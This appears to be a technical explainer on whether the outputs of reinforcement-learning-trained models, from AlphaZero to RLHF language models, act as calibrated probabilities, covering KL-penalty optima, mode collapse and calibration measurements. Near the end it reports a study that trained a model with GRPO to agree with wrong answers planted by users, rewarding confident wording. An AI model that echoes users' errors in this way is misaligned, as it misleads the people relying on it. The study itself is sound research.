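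When a policy for rock-paper-scissors outputs one third for rock, that number is how often the policy plays rock. It doesn't measure uncertainty about the rules or about which move is best, and further study of the game would not change it. A forecaster predicting the opponent's next move may also assign one third to each option, but a hint about that move would change the forecast.

The expected reward is still linear when the opponent's move probabilities are fixed. If the opponent plays rock 40% of the time and each of the other moves 30% of the time, the best response is paper every time. If the opponent plays all three equally often, every policy earns zero on average, so the objective is flat again. Equal probabilities are uniquely safe only because an opponent can exploit any other policy. Two networks that are each trained on their own reward can therefore cycle through rock, paper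 and scissors instead of settling at one third for each move.

### Value networks

Reinforcement learning systems often contain outputs that are forecasts. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, its network takes a board position and produces a probability p(a) for each move and a single number v, called the value. The training loss for one position is

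(z − v)² − Σ s(a) ln p(a),

plus a penalty on large weights. Here z is the final result of the game, coded as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and s(a) comes from AlphaZero's search for good moves.

Squared error elicits the mean, so v estimates the average result from that position. A value of 0.4 could mean a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, or a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of a draw. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss, so its value output estimated the probability of winning. Lc0, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero, removes the ambiguity by giving separate figures for a win, a draw and a loss, according to its *Alphazero Primer*.

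The value output predicts the results of games AlphaZero plays against itself, so a beginner might well lose from a position with a value of 0.4. The value also influences those games, because the search uses it to choose moves. But the gradient treats the result of each finished game as fixed, so training does not reward the network for making results easier to predict.

### Reward models

The reward model in RLHF gives every response a score r, which it learns from raters' choices between pairs of responses. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the usual method converts two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model:

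P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Training minimises the log loss on the raters' choices, so the formula's result estimates the chance that a rater prefers A. Only the difference between the two scores affects the result, so scores of 2.00 and 1.15 give the same probability, 0.70, as scores of 12.00 and 11.15. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against treating a single raw score as a measure of a response's quality.

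These probabilities can be accurate. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared the difference between two responses' scores with how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. Models trained only on judgements of helpfulness were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found that reward models' calibration correlates strongly but not perfectly with their accuracy on a standard benchmark. A model can therefore be good at picking the preferred response and still misjudge how divided the raters are.

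A calibrated reward model does not make the language model calibrated. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the reward model has learned this exactly, so it scores A 0.85 higher than B. If developers train a language model on these scores without a KL penalty, the average gradient on A's logit advantage over B is π(1 − π) × 0.85, where π is the model's probability of A. This is positive whenever π is between 0 and 1, so π climbs towards 1 and the model's responses stop reflecting the preference of the other 30% of raters.

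The same two kinds of output appear when a model judges correctness instead of preference. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trained a small model to give a probability for each option in a question, using the sum of the log loss and the Brier score. It then used this model as the only judge in the reward training of a second model, which wrote answers. The share of correct answers rose from 37% to 52%. The judge's outputs are forecasts of which option is correct, while the second model's outputs are a policy for earning reward from the judge.

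### AlphaZero's move probabilities

AlphaZero trains its move probabilities with a forecaster's loss, but the target comes from a search for good results. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves with a high network probability, a high value and few visits so far. Each move's share of the visits becomes its target, s(a).

If 100 simulations visit three moves 60, 30 and 10 times, the log loss for that position is lowest when the network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output of 0.6 is therefore a prediction of the first move's share of the visits, not the chance that the move wins or that it is the best move. The targets also depend on a temperature that AlphaZero applies to the visit counts, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) describes. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the counts and divides by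 the sum of the squares, which changes the targets to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 without any new information about the position.

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the search approximately solves its own reward problem, which is to maximize the value of its moves minus a penalty for departing from the network's current probabilities. The log loss then trains the network to copy the solution. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes that the search makes new games slightly better than the earlier ones in the training data, so the network keeps imitating a somewhat stronger player. Its move probabilities accurately predict the search's policy, and the next search uses them as a policy.

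### One label, several meanings

The meaning of an output depends on the loss and the target, so the name "reinforcement learning" is a poor guide to it. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of small transformer in three ways, and its outputs meant something different each time.

| Training | What the model learns to output |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example paths | Each next node's frequency in the examples |
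| Policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 | No probability for invalid nodes, and an arbitrary split among valid ones |
| Q-learning with a reward at each step | Logits that give the value of each next node |

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, uses squared error to fit each logit to the reward for a step plus the highest logit at the following step. The logit for a possible next node, other than the target, approaches 1 if the current node links to it and it can lead to the target, 0 if only one of these is true, and −1 if neither is. All valid nodes get equal logits, so the network's outputs stay diverse. When Wang and colleagues gave a reward only for the complete path, Q-learning failed, and its logits no longer distinguished valid nodes from invalid ones.

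Even among methods that reward only correct answers, the choice of algorithm can determine whether the output settles at 0.7 or rises to 1. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms maximise an increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. REINFORCE maximises the probability itself, and GRPO maximises something close to the arcsine of its square root. A form of rejection sampling, which samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers and then trains on those, maximises the logarithm of the probability.

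Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these to the plain probability, since a flexible enough model does best under all of them by giving correct answers all the probability. Their argument assumes that the model can tell the questions apart. If it cannot, and A is right 70% of the time, rejection sampling maximises

0.7 ln π + 0.3 ln(1 − π),

which is the log loss with its sign reversed, so the best output is 0.7. Under REINFORCE and GRPO the best output is 1.

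Changing what counts as a success can have a similar effect. If the model gives two independent answers and earns a point when at least one is right, its expected reward is 1 − [0.7(1 − π)² + 0.3π²]. The bracketed term is half the expected Brier loss, so the best output is again 0.7. The match is exact only for two options and two attempts. With four attempts and three possible answers that are right 62.5%, 12.5% and 25% of the time, Fan calculates that the best outputs are about 0.51, 0.16 and 0.33, which are more evenly spread than the true frequencies.

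## Does a penalty for leaving the pretrained model keep the outputs probabilities?

Reward training alone pushes a calibrated output of 0.7 towards 1. A KL penalty for moving away from the reference model can stop the output short of 1, but doesn't hold it at 0.7. The best output under the penalty, which trained networks often don't reach, combines the reference model's probability with the reward. For some rewards this combination is a genuine probability, but of what the model would write rather than of what is true.

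### The best policy under a penalty

Let π₀(a) be the reference model's probability for answer a. The penalised objective is

J = Σ π(a) R(a) − β D(π‖π₀),

where β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. The trained model comes first in the divergence, an order that researchers call reverse KL. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(R(a)/β) over all answers, so that π* sums to one. Solving for the reward gives R(a) = β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

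J = β ln Z − β D(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Maximising a penalised reward therefore means matching a target distribution, which depends on the reference model, the reward and β.

Suppose the reference model is calibrated and outputs 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If each correct answer earns one point, the expected rewards are also 0.7 and 0.3. The reference model's odds of A are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and the formula multiplies these odds by exp(0.4/β).

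| β | Factor | Odds of A | Best output for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.04 | 2.43 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 1.49 | 3.48 | 0.777 |
| 0.1 | 54.6 | 127 | 0.992 |

No value of β keeps the output at exactly 0.7, because the penalty has no slope there. Let d be A's logit minus B's, and d₀ the same difference in the reference model. The average push on d is

π(1 − π)(0.4 − β(d − d₀)).

At the start, d equals d₀, so the penalty contributes nothing and the push is 0.084. The push reaches zero once d has risen by 0.4/β. The output would stay at its starting value only if both answers had the same expected reward.

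### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(R/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π* is the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies each text's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that text, then rescales the results to sum to one.

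The update follows Bayes' rule exactly if β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is good, for example that it is inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and readers accept A 25% of the time and B every time. Multiplying each reply's probability by its acceptance rate gives 0.2 for both, so π* gives each reply a probability of 0.5. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every reply that a reader rejects would produce the same distribution. Each 0.5 is therefore the probability that the reference model wrote that reply, given that a reader accepted it.

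The posterior probability of an answer differs from the probability that the answer is true. In 100 samples from the calibrated model, 70 are A, of which 49 are right, and 30 are B, of which 9 are right. If the reward is the logarithm of each answer's chance of being right, the posterior for A is 49 / 58 = 0.845. This is A's share of the right answers, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

Ordinary rewards seldom satisfy the condition for a literal Bayesian update. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, so only the differences between rewards matter. Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, equal to their probabilities of being good. The formula treats B as 67% as likely to be good as A when β is 1, and as 1.8% as likely when β is 0.1. The true ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, or 43%, which requires a β of about 0.47. Even with the right β, the accuracy of the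 output probabilities depends on the accuracy of the prior and on whether training reaches the optimum.

With a learned reward model, the output probabilities can happen to match the split among raters. If 70% of raters prefer response A to response B, the reward model scores A 0.85 higher than B. When the reference model gives both responses the same probability and β is 1, the optimal probability of A is also 0.70. When β is 0.1, it is 0.9998.

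Korbak and colleagues argue that penalised training works because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. Reward maximisation without the penalty degrades a language model, while some methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well. They admit that their account doesn't yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the reference model. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) distinguishes the mathematical result from the stronger claim that models trained with RLHF in practice are best seen as conditional models. Korbak adds that nothing in the objective explicitly rewards uncertainty estimates that track a model's errors.

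### Reading the reward from the change in logits

Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

β ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) = R(a) − β ln Z.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) uses this identity to train a policy by regression. The last term is unknown, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so subtracting one response's value from another's cancels it. DPO relies on this cancellation when it replaces the two rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the log-ratios.

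In the example with β = 0.1, the log-ratio is ln(0.992/0.7) = 0.35 for A and −3.65 for B. The difference is 4, and multiplying by β recovers the reward gap of 0.4. Anyone who has both models and knows β can therefore work out how much more reward A earned, provided training reached the optimum. The trained model alone isn't enough, because its 0.992 could also come from a reference output of 0.5 and a reward gap of about 0.485.

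The identity holds for whole responses. For a single token, the optimum shifts the logit by the log of the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's continuations after that token, plus a constant. Suppose one token leads to rewards of 1 and 0 equally often, and another always leads to a reward of 0.5. Their expected rewards are equal, but with β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the odds of the first token relative to the second by about 74. Zhang notes that multiplying targets built from each token's expected reward does not generally give the optimum for whole responses.

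### When a temperature would undo the shift

If the reward is k times the logarithm of the reference probability, plus a constant, then π*(a) is proportional to π₀(a) raised to the power 1 + k/β. Dividing the trained model's logits by a temperature of 1 + k/β then restores the reference model exactly, and the same temperature works for every question.

If correct answers are rewarded and the reference model is calibrated, an answer's expected reward is proportional to the probability the reference model gives it, not to the logarithm of that probability. The table uses two-option questions and a β of 0.1. Its last column applies the temperature that is right for the 0.70 question to every question.

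| Reference output | Best output under the penalty | Temperature that restores it | Output at temperature 5.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.769 | 5.98 | 0.552 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 5.72 | 0.700 |
| 0.90 | 0.99996 | 4.64 | 0.856 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999994 | 3.13 | 0.925 |

A single temperature works well for the uncertain questions, where the reward gap is close to half the difference between the reference logits, but it makes the model underconfident on the easy ones. With some other rewards, no temperature works. Suppose the reference model gives a blunt reply probability 0.6 and a polite one 0.4, and only the polite reply earns a point. At β = 1, the optimal probability for the blunt reply is 0.356. No temperature can restore the 0.6, because the polite reply is now more probable and changing the temperature can't reverse that order.

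Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus, which pays the model for spreading its outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that a bonus of weight η changes the optimum to

π₀(a)^(β/(β+η)) exp(R(a)/(β+η)),

up to rescaling. The bonus therefore acts like a temperature on the reference model and also weakens the reward. For the special reward above, setting η equal to k leaves the reference model unchanged.

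### Optima with little variety

GX-Chen and colleagues mainly argue that, at common settings, the optimum itself has little variety. With β = 0.001 and two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every output the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The two results are compatible, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition even though nobody will ever sample it.

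If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference model, whatever the penalty strength β. Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. When the rewards differ, which answer is more likely can depend on β. One simulation had a common answer with a reward of 0.75 and another with a reward of 1 that was about a seventh as likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that they become equally likely at a β of about 0.132. In the simulation, the common answer was more likely at the optimum for a β of 0.15, and the rarer one was more likely for a β of 0.10.

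GX-Chen and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The exact optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so the objective alone does not explain a complete collapse. Random drift from sampling, which Wang and colleagues demonstrated on path-finding, probably contributed.

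### Networks that cannot represent the optimum

Dymetman proves that when a pass-or-fail reward leaves many policies tied for the best score, the penalty selects one of them. As the penalty's weight β shrinks, the optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the reference model with failing outputs removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. The filtered model gives each text its probability under the reference model, conditional on passing.

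The same β can produce very different pass rates, because the penalised optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of passing by exp(1/β). A 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the pass rate and computing β from it.

A network may be unable to represent the filtered model. It can easily reproduce one text, because it only has to learn the next token at each step. To cover all valid texts in the right proportions, it has to coordinate its choices across steps, and for some simple checks no standard language model can do this. The best policy the network can represent then depends on β. Suppose one policy always writes the same valid text, which had a reference probability of 0.05, so the policy's divergence is −ln 0.05 = 3.0. Another policy writes many valid texts in roughly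 the right proportions, passes 95% of the time and has a divergence of 1.0. With β = 0.1, the objective is 0.70 for the repetitive policy and 0.85 for the varied one. With β = 0.01, the repetitive policy scores higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.94.

Dymetman tested this on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model chooses its last token based only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. It can still pass reliably by repeating a single token or always writing one valid sequence.

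| β | Probability of 000 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.04 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 and gives roughly 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that contain more than one distinct token. At β = 0.2, the trained model already put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At the smallest values of β, its total variation distance from the filtered model (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) was about 0.67. A model of the same kind could have come within 0.37 of the filtered model.

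However, the model that matched the filtered model more closely passed only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model. It minimised forward KL, the divergence with the filtered model as the first argument. A developer who wants correct outputs might reasonably prefer the collapsed model.

Dymetman also trained a model that could represent the filtered model exactly. This model still collapsed at small values of β, because the early push towards valid outputs drove it to a single one. Starting from a model trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. Dymetman presents the collapse of real language models as a qualitative prediction from this mechanism and does not prove it.

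*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact version of the same preference. Suppose a target distribution mixes three kinds of video that don't overlap, in shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a small network can reproduce only one kind. The reverse KL from reproducing one kind perfectly is minus the logarithm of its share, or 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61 respectively. The network therefore does best by reproducing the most common kind, regardless of how the other half of the target is divided between the remaining two.

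### The penalty as software computes it

The formula for π* also assumes that training follows the slope of the stated objective. Nobody can compute the divergence over all possible responses, so training software estimates it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimate can be right on average while its slope is wrong.

The simplest estimate is the log-ratio between the trained model's probability for a sampled response and the reference model's. Subtracting it from the reward, scaled by β, gives the correct average slope. Adding it directly to the loss gives an average slope of zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect however large β is. GRPO adds a different estimate to the loss, and its slope is also biased. For an answer of one token, it is the slope of the forward KL divergence, D(π₀‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the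 optimum under that penalty:

π(a) = β π₀(a) / (Λ − R(a)),

where Λ is the number above every reward that makes the outputs sum to one. In the running example this gives 0.771 for A at β = 1 and 0.937 at β = 0.1, compared with 0.777 and 0.992 under reverse KL. Shah and colleagues trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The version with the correct slope was stable and gave better results, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, which removes the reference model from the objective.

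### Matching a target distribution instead

If penalised reward training is an indirect way of matching a distribution, developers can choose the distribution first and train towards it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses the filtered model as the target. Reverse KL to this target is infinite for any network that gives failing outputs some probability, so the paper uses a family of divergences that range from nearly reverse KL to forward KL. Forward KL penalises a network for giving little probability to any text in the target. On a benchmark of theorem proving in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the method had the best coverage of those compared. Moving towards forward KL makes the outputs more varied but lowers precision somewhat.

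*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss term that applies to each group of sampled responses. Each response has a target share of the group proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a constant, and the term penalises the squared difference between the target shares and the model's own. On a set of hard optimisation problems, solutions scored 43.9% for quality with this method, compared with 40.1% under GRPO. But the method calculates the model's shares from the average log probability per token, not from the probability of the whole response. If a response of 10 tokens and one of 20 both average −0.5 per token, the method treats them as equally likely, although the model is about 150 times as likely to write the shorter one.

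Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the divergence matters. Li and colleagues blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity, as do Kruszewski and colleagues. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that a sufficiently flexible network reaches the same target under either direction, so diversity depends on the target. Li and colleagues' own argument partly supports this reply. They argue that without an entropy term the target shrinks to the single best response, and forward KL to that target would also produce a single response. Dymetman's experiment shows that the direction can matter a great deal when a network cannot represent the target.

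GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward so that the optimal model gives equal probability to every answer above a quality threshold. Each of these answers gets a bonus of β times the logarithm of how much rarer it is, under the reference model, than one chosen good answer. In the task of picking 1 or 2, many runs learned to give both numbers about equally often. Making the probabilities equal removes information for a reader who wants to use them. If the reference model gave two acceptable diagnoses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 because one is three times as common, the new target would no longer show that difference.

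*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a target that can preserve it. The method divides each sampled answer's reward by the model's current probability for that answer, which leads to outputs proportional to reward. When A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, and the update treats the divisor as fixed, the average push on A's logit advantage is

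π × (0.7/π) × (1 − π) + (1 − π) × (0.3/(1 − π)) × (−π) = 0.7 − π.

Dividing the reward by the model's probability for the answer gives the same push as the log loss, so the output settles at 0.7. Adding a KL penalty towards a calibrated reference model doesn't change this, because the pushes from the reward and the penalty are both zero at 0.7. The division does make training noisier, because the reward for a correct answer is multiplied by 1,000 when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.001.

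## How does measured calibration change after reward training?

Base models are usually well calibrated on questions they answer directly, while reward-trained models are usually overconfident. The size of the calibration error varies widely with the model, the question format and how researchers measure confidence. Most before-and-after comparisons change the training data and prompt format as well as the objective, so only a few experiments provide much evidence about the effect of the reward itself.

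### Early measurements

The first evidence came from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. The largest models' output probabilities closely matched how often each option was correct. Calibration improved with model size and with five worked examples in the prompt. Good calibration also required showing the models the lettered options before they chose, and replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

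Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models after RLHF, whose outputs seemed badly calibrated. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests. With two options, that temperature turns an output of 0.9 into 0.71 and an output of 0.99 into 0.86. Since this single adjustment removed most of the error, RLHF had probably pushed the outputs towards 0 and 1 while leaving much of the information in them intact.

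The best-known evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams for GPT-4 that OpenAI published in 2023. They show the model's binned probabilities for all four answer letters on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Before post-training, the points lie almost on the diagonal and the ECE is 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, many points are far from the diagonal and the ECE is 0.074.

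The ECE of 0.074 counts all four letters, which makes the error look smaller than it would for the chosen answer alone. Suppose a model gives its top letter a probability of 0.95 on every question and is right 80% of the time. The gap for the top letter is 0.15. The other three letters have an average probability of 0.017 and are each correct 6.7% of the time, a gap of 0.05. Averaged over all four letters, the ECE is 0.075, half the value for the top letter. Many other papers count only the top letter, so their figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's plots.

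The plots also cover only one model and one set of questions. Post-training usually combines SFT, reward training and a switch to a chat format, and two snapshots cannot show which of these caused the change. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the output probabilities of Llama 70B, an open model, were also generally less calibrated after RLHF.

For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues had a base model propose an answer and then judge whether that answer was true or false. The probability the model gives to "True" is a forecast that the answer is correct, which is separate from the probability of generating that answer. These forecasts were well calibrated when the prompt included examples of the task, and less so without them. The models tended to overestimate the chance that their own answers were true, but they judged an answer better after being shown several of their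 other attempts. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues measured the calibration of open-ended answers without asking the model to judge its own answers. For each question, they put five example questions and answers in the prompt and sampled 50 responses at a temperature of 1. Software extracted the final result from most mathematics answers. A second language model reduced each of the other responses to a short answer and grouped the short answers that had the same meaning.

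Semantic confidence is the share of a model's responses to a question that give the most common answer, however they word it. If 35 of 50 responses give Canberra as Australia's capital, the semantic confidence is 0.7. A model is semantically calibrated if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7, and likewise at every other level.

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on the log loss should produce semantic calibration in many cases, even though the loss scores tokens and not the meaning of an answer. Their argument builds on the earlier result that a predictor is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its outputs lowers its loss.

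Suppose a base model's top answer is right only 60% of the time on questions where its semantic confidence is 0.7. The model could lower its log loss by scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of the top answer, so that their total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, and scaling up everything else from 0.3 to 0.4. When the top answer is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154. When it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288. The average change is 0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023, so pretraining would tend to produce this adjustment if the network could learn it.

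A language model can make this adjustment only through its next-token outputs. To do so, it needs to know at each step how likely it is to end up giving its top answer. Let g be that chance before the next word and g′ the chance after it. The new output for the word is

old output × (1 − g′ + m g′) / (1 − g + m g),

where m is the factor by which the odds of the top answer must change. Here m is (0.6/0.4) / (0.7/0.3) = 0.643. The table applies the formula to the first word of an answer about Australia's capital.

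| First word | Old output | Chance of ending with Canberra | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

The output for "The" stays the same, because a sentence beginning that way is as likely as before to end with Canberra. At the city's name, the model lowers the probability of Canberra from 0.7 to 0.6. The total probability of Canberra is then 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.60, as intended.

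To do this, the model has to predict, before it has chosen any words, how often it would give each answer, but it doesn't have to identify which answer is correct. If it can make that prediction, the adjustment is simple, and a well-trained base model should already have made it.

Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only part of this argument. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, and that a small circuit could compute such an adjustment from the model's running estimate of its own answer. They assume that pretraining finds every easily learned improvement, including on the kind of question being tested. This assumption could fail for questions about popular misconceptions, where the answers in ordinary text differ from those in the answer key.

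### Results from 650 evaluations

The argument leads to three predictions. First, base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Second, post-training with RLHF, RLVR or DPO can break this calibration, because these methods don't minimise the log loss on answers. Third, reasoning before answering can break it even in a base model, because the model cannot predict at the start which answer its reasoning will reach.

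Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. They used base and instruction-tuned models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for models such as GPT-4o). Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out its reasoning.

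| Model | Response | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Phrase or sentence | Nearly always good |
| Base | Reasoning first | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Instruction-tuned | Phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned | Reasoning first | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated at every size, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on lettered options improves with size, but semantic calibration showed no such trend. A small model gets more answers wrong, and its answers also vary more from sample to sample.

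The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, but doesn't rule it out. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident, as expected from the reward objective, though developers had trained them with different mixtures of methods and data.

One comparison used three models based on Mistral-7B: the base model, a model trained with SFT, and a model trained with SFT and then DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. SFT also turns a base model into an assistant, but it harmed calibration much less here than the DPO stage that followed. The DPO stage changed the data as well as the loss, since it trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

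Reasoning caused calibration errors even without reward training. Suppose a base model attempts a mathematics problem 50 times, gets the right answer 30 times and makes scattered mistakes in the other 20, so its semantic confidence is 0.6. If the most common answer to such problems is almost always right, the model is underconfident by nearly 0.4. Reward training that concentrates probability on the most common answer would improve calibration on these problems. The same shift can raise or lower the measured error, depending on the model's calibration before training.

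Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and all three response styles, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. The underlying model was usually well calibrated when the add-on learned this task well, and usually worse calibrated when it didn't, which could happen if the answer depended on long reasoning. The test doesn't require correct answers, so it can help predict whether a base model is calibrated on questions without an answer key.

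### Separating the reward from the data and the format

A cleaner test of the objective is to train copies of one model on the same data with different losses. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, did this with Qwen3-4B, an open model, using SFT, DPO and GRPO, and tested the results on seven benchmarks. For questions with a fixed set of labels, the confidence was the chosen label's share of the probability the model gave to all the labels. For other questions, the model answered and then judged its answer with "Yes" or "No", much as in Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false test.

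Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduced the average expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. SFT also raised the chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random incorrect one, from 0.806 to 0.879.

This is good evidence that the loss matters when the data stay the same. However, Qwen3-4B had already been through GRPO, so the experiment shows that log-loss training can repair a reward-trained model, but doesn't measure how much calibration a base model would lose. The training data also covered the same seven benchmarks as the tests. The training labels recorded which answers were correct, so the log loss pushed outputs towards frequencies of correctness, whereas SFT on people's best guesses would have a different target.

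Xie and colleagues also measured five open models before any further training. Average ECE across tasks ranged from 0.111 for GLM-4 9B to 0.256 for Gemma-3 4B. These averages can hide both very good and very bad calibration in the same model. GLM-4 had an ECE of 0.016 on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, but 0.315 when judging its own answers to trivia questions.

In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of overconfidence inside the network. They converted the internal state at each layer of Llama-3.1 8B into a provisional distribution over the answer letters, then compared the base and post-trained versions on MMLU. When both versions chose the same answer, these distributions stayed close through the layers, but the post-trained version ended with higher confidence.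 When they chose different answers, the distributions separated sharply at a middle layer.

We would expect the first pattern if post-training mainly gives more probability to answers the base model already favoured. The pattern doesn't establish that the reward caused the change, because the post-trained version differs from the base model in several ways. In the second pattern, the model reaches its answer differently than before, so its old confidence is a poor guide to the new answer.

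The chat format itself affects a model's confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the same answer comes from the user. Comparing a base model on plain text with a chat model in a conversation therefore changes both the weights and the format. Testing both models in both formats would separate the two effects.

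One recent experiment found almost no change in calibration after reward training. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident words. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the model's ECE was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after. A difference at least this large would be quite likely by chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the collapse described in the title.

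It doesn't show that reward training is harmless either. The 95% confidence intervals for the ECE were more than 0.05 wide, so the test was too small to detect a change of 0.006. Training was also short and included a KL penalty. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled responses, so it had few chances to earn the reward for agreeing. The reward concerned answers a user had suggested, whereas the test measured confidence in ordinary exam answers. Qwen3-8B also seems to have been instruction-tuned already, so it was probably not a true base model.

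### Reward models and confident wording

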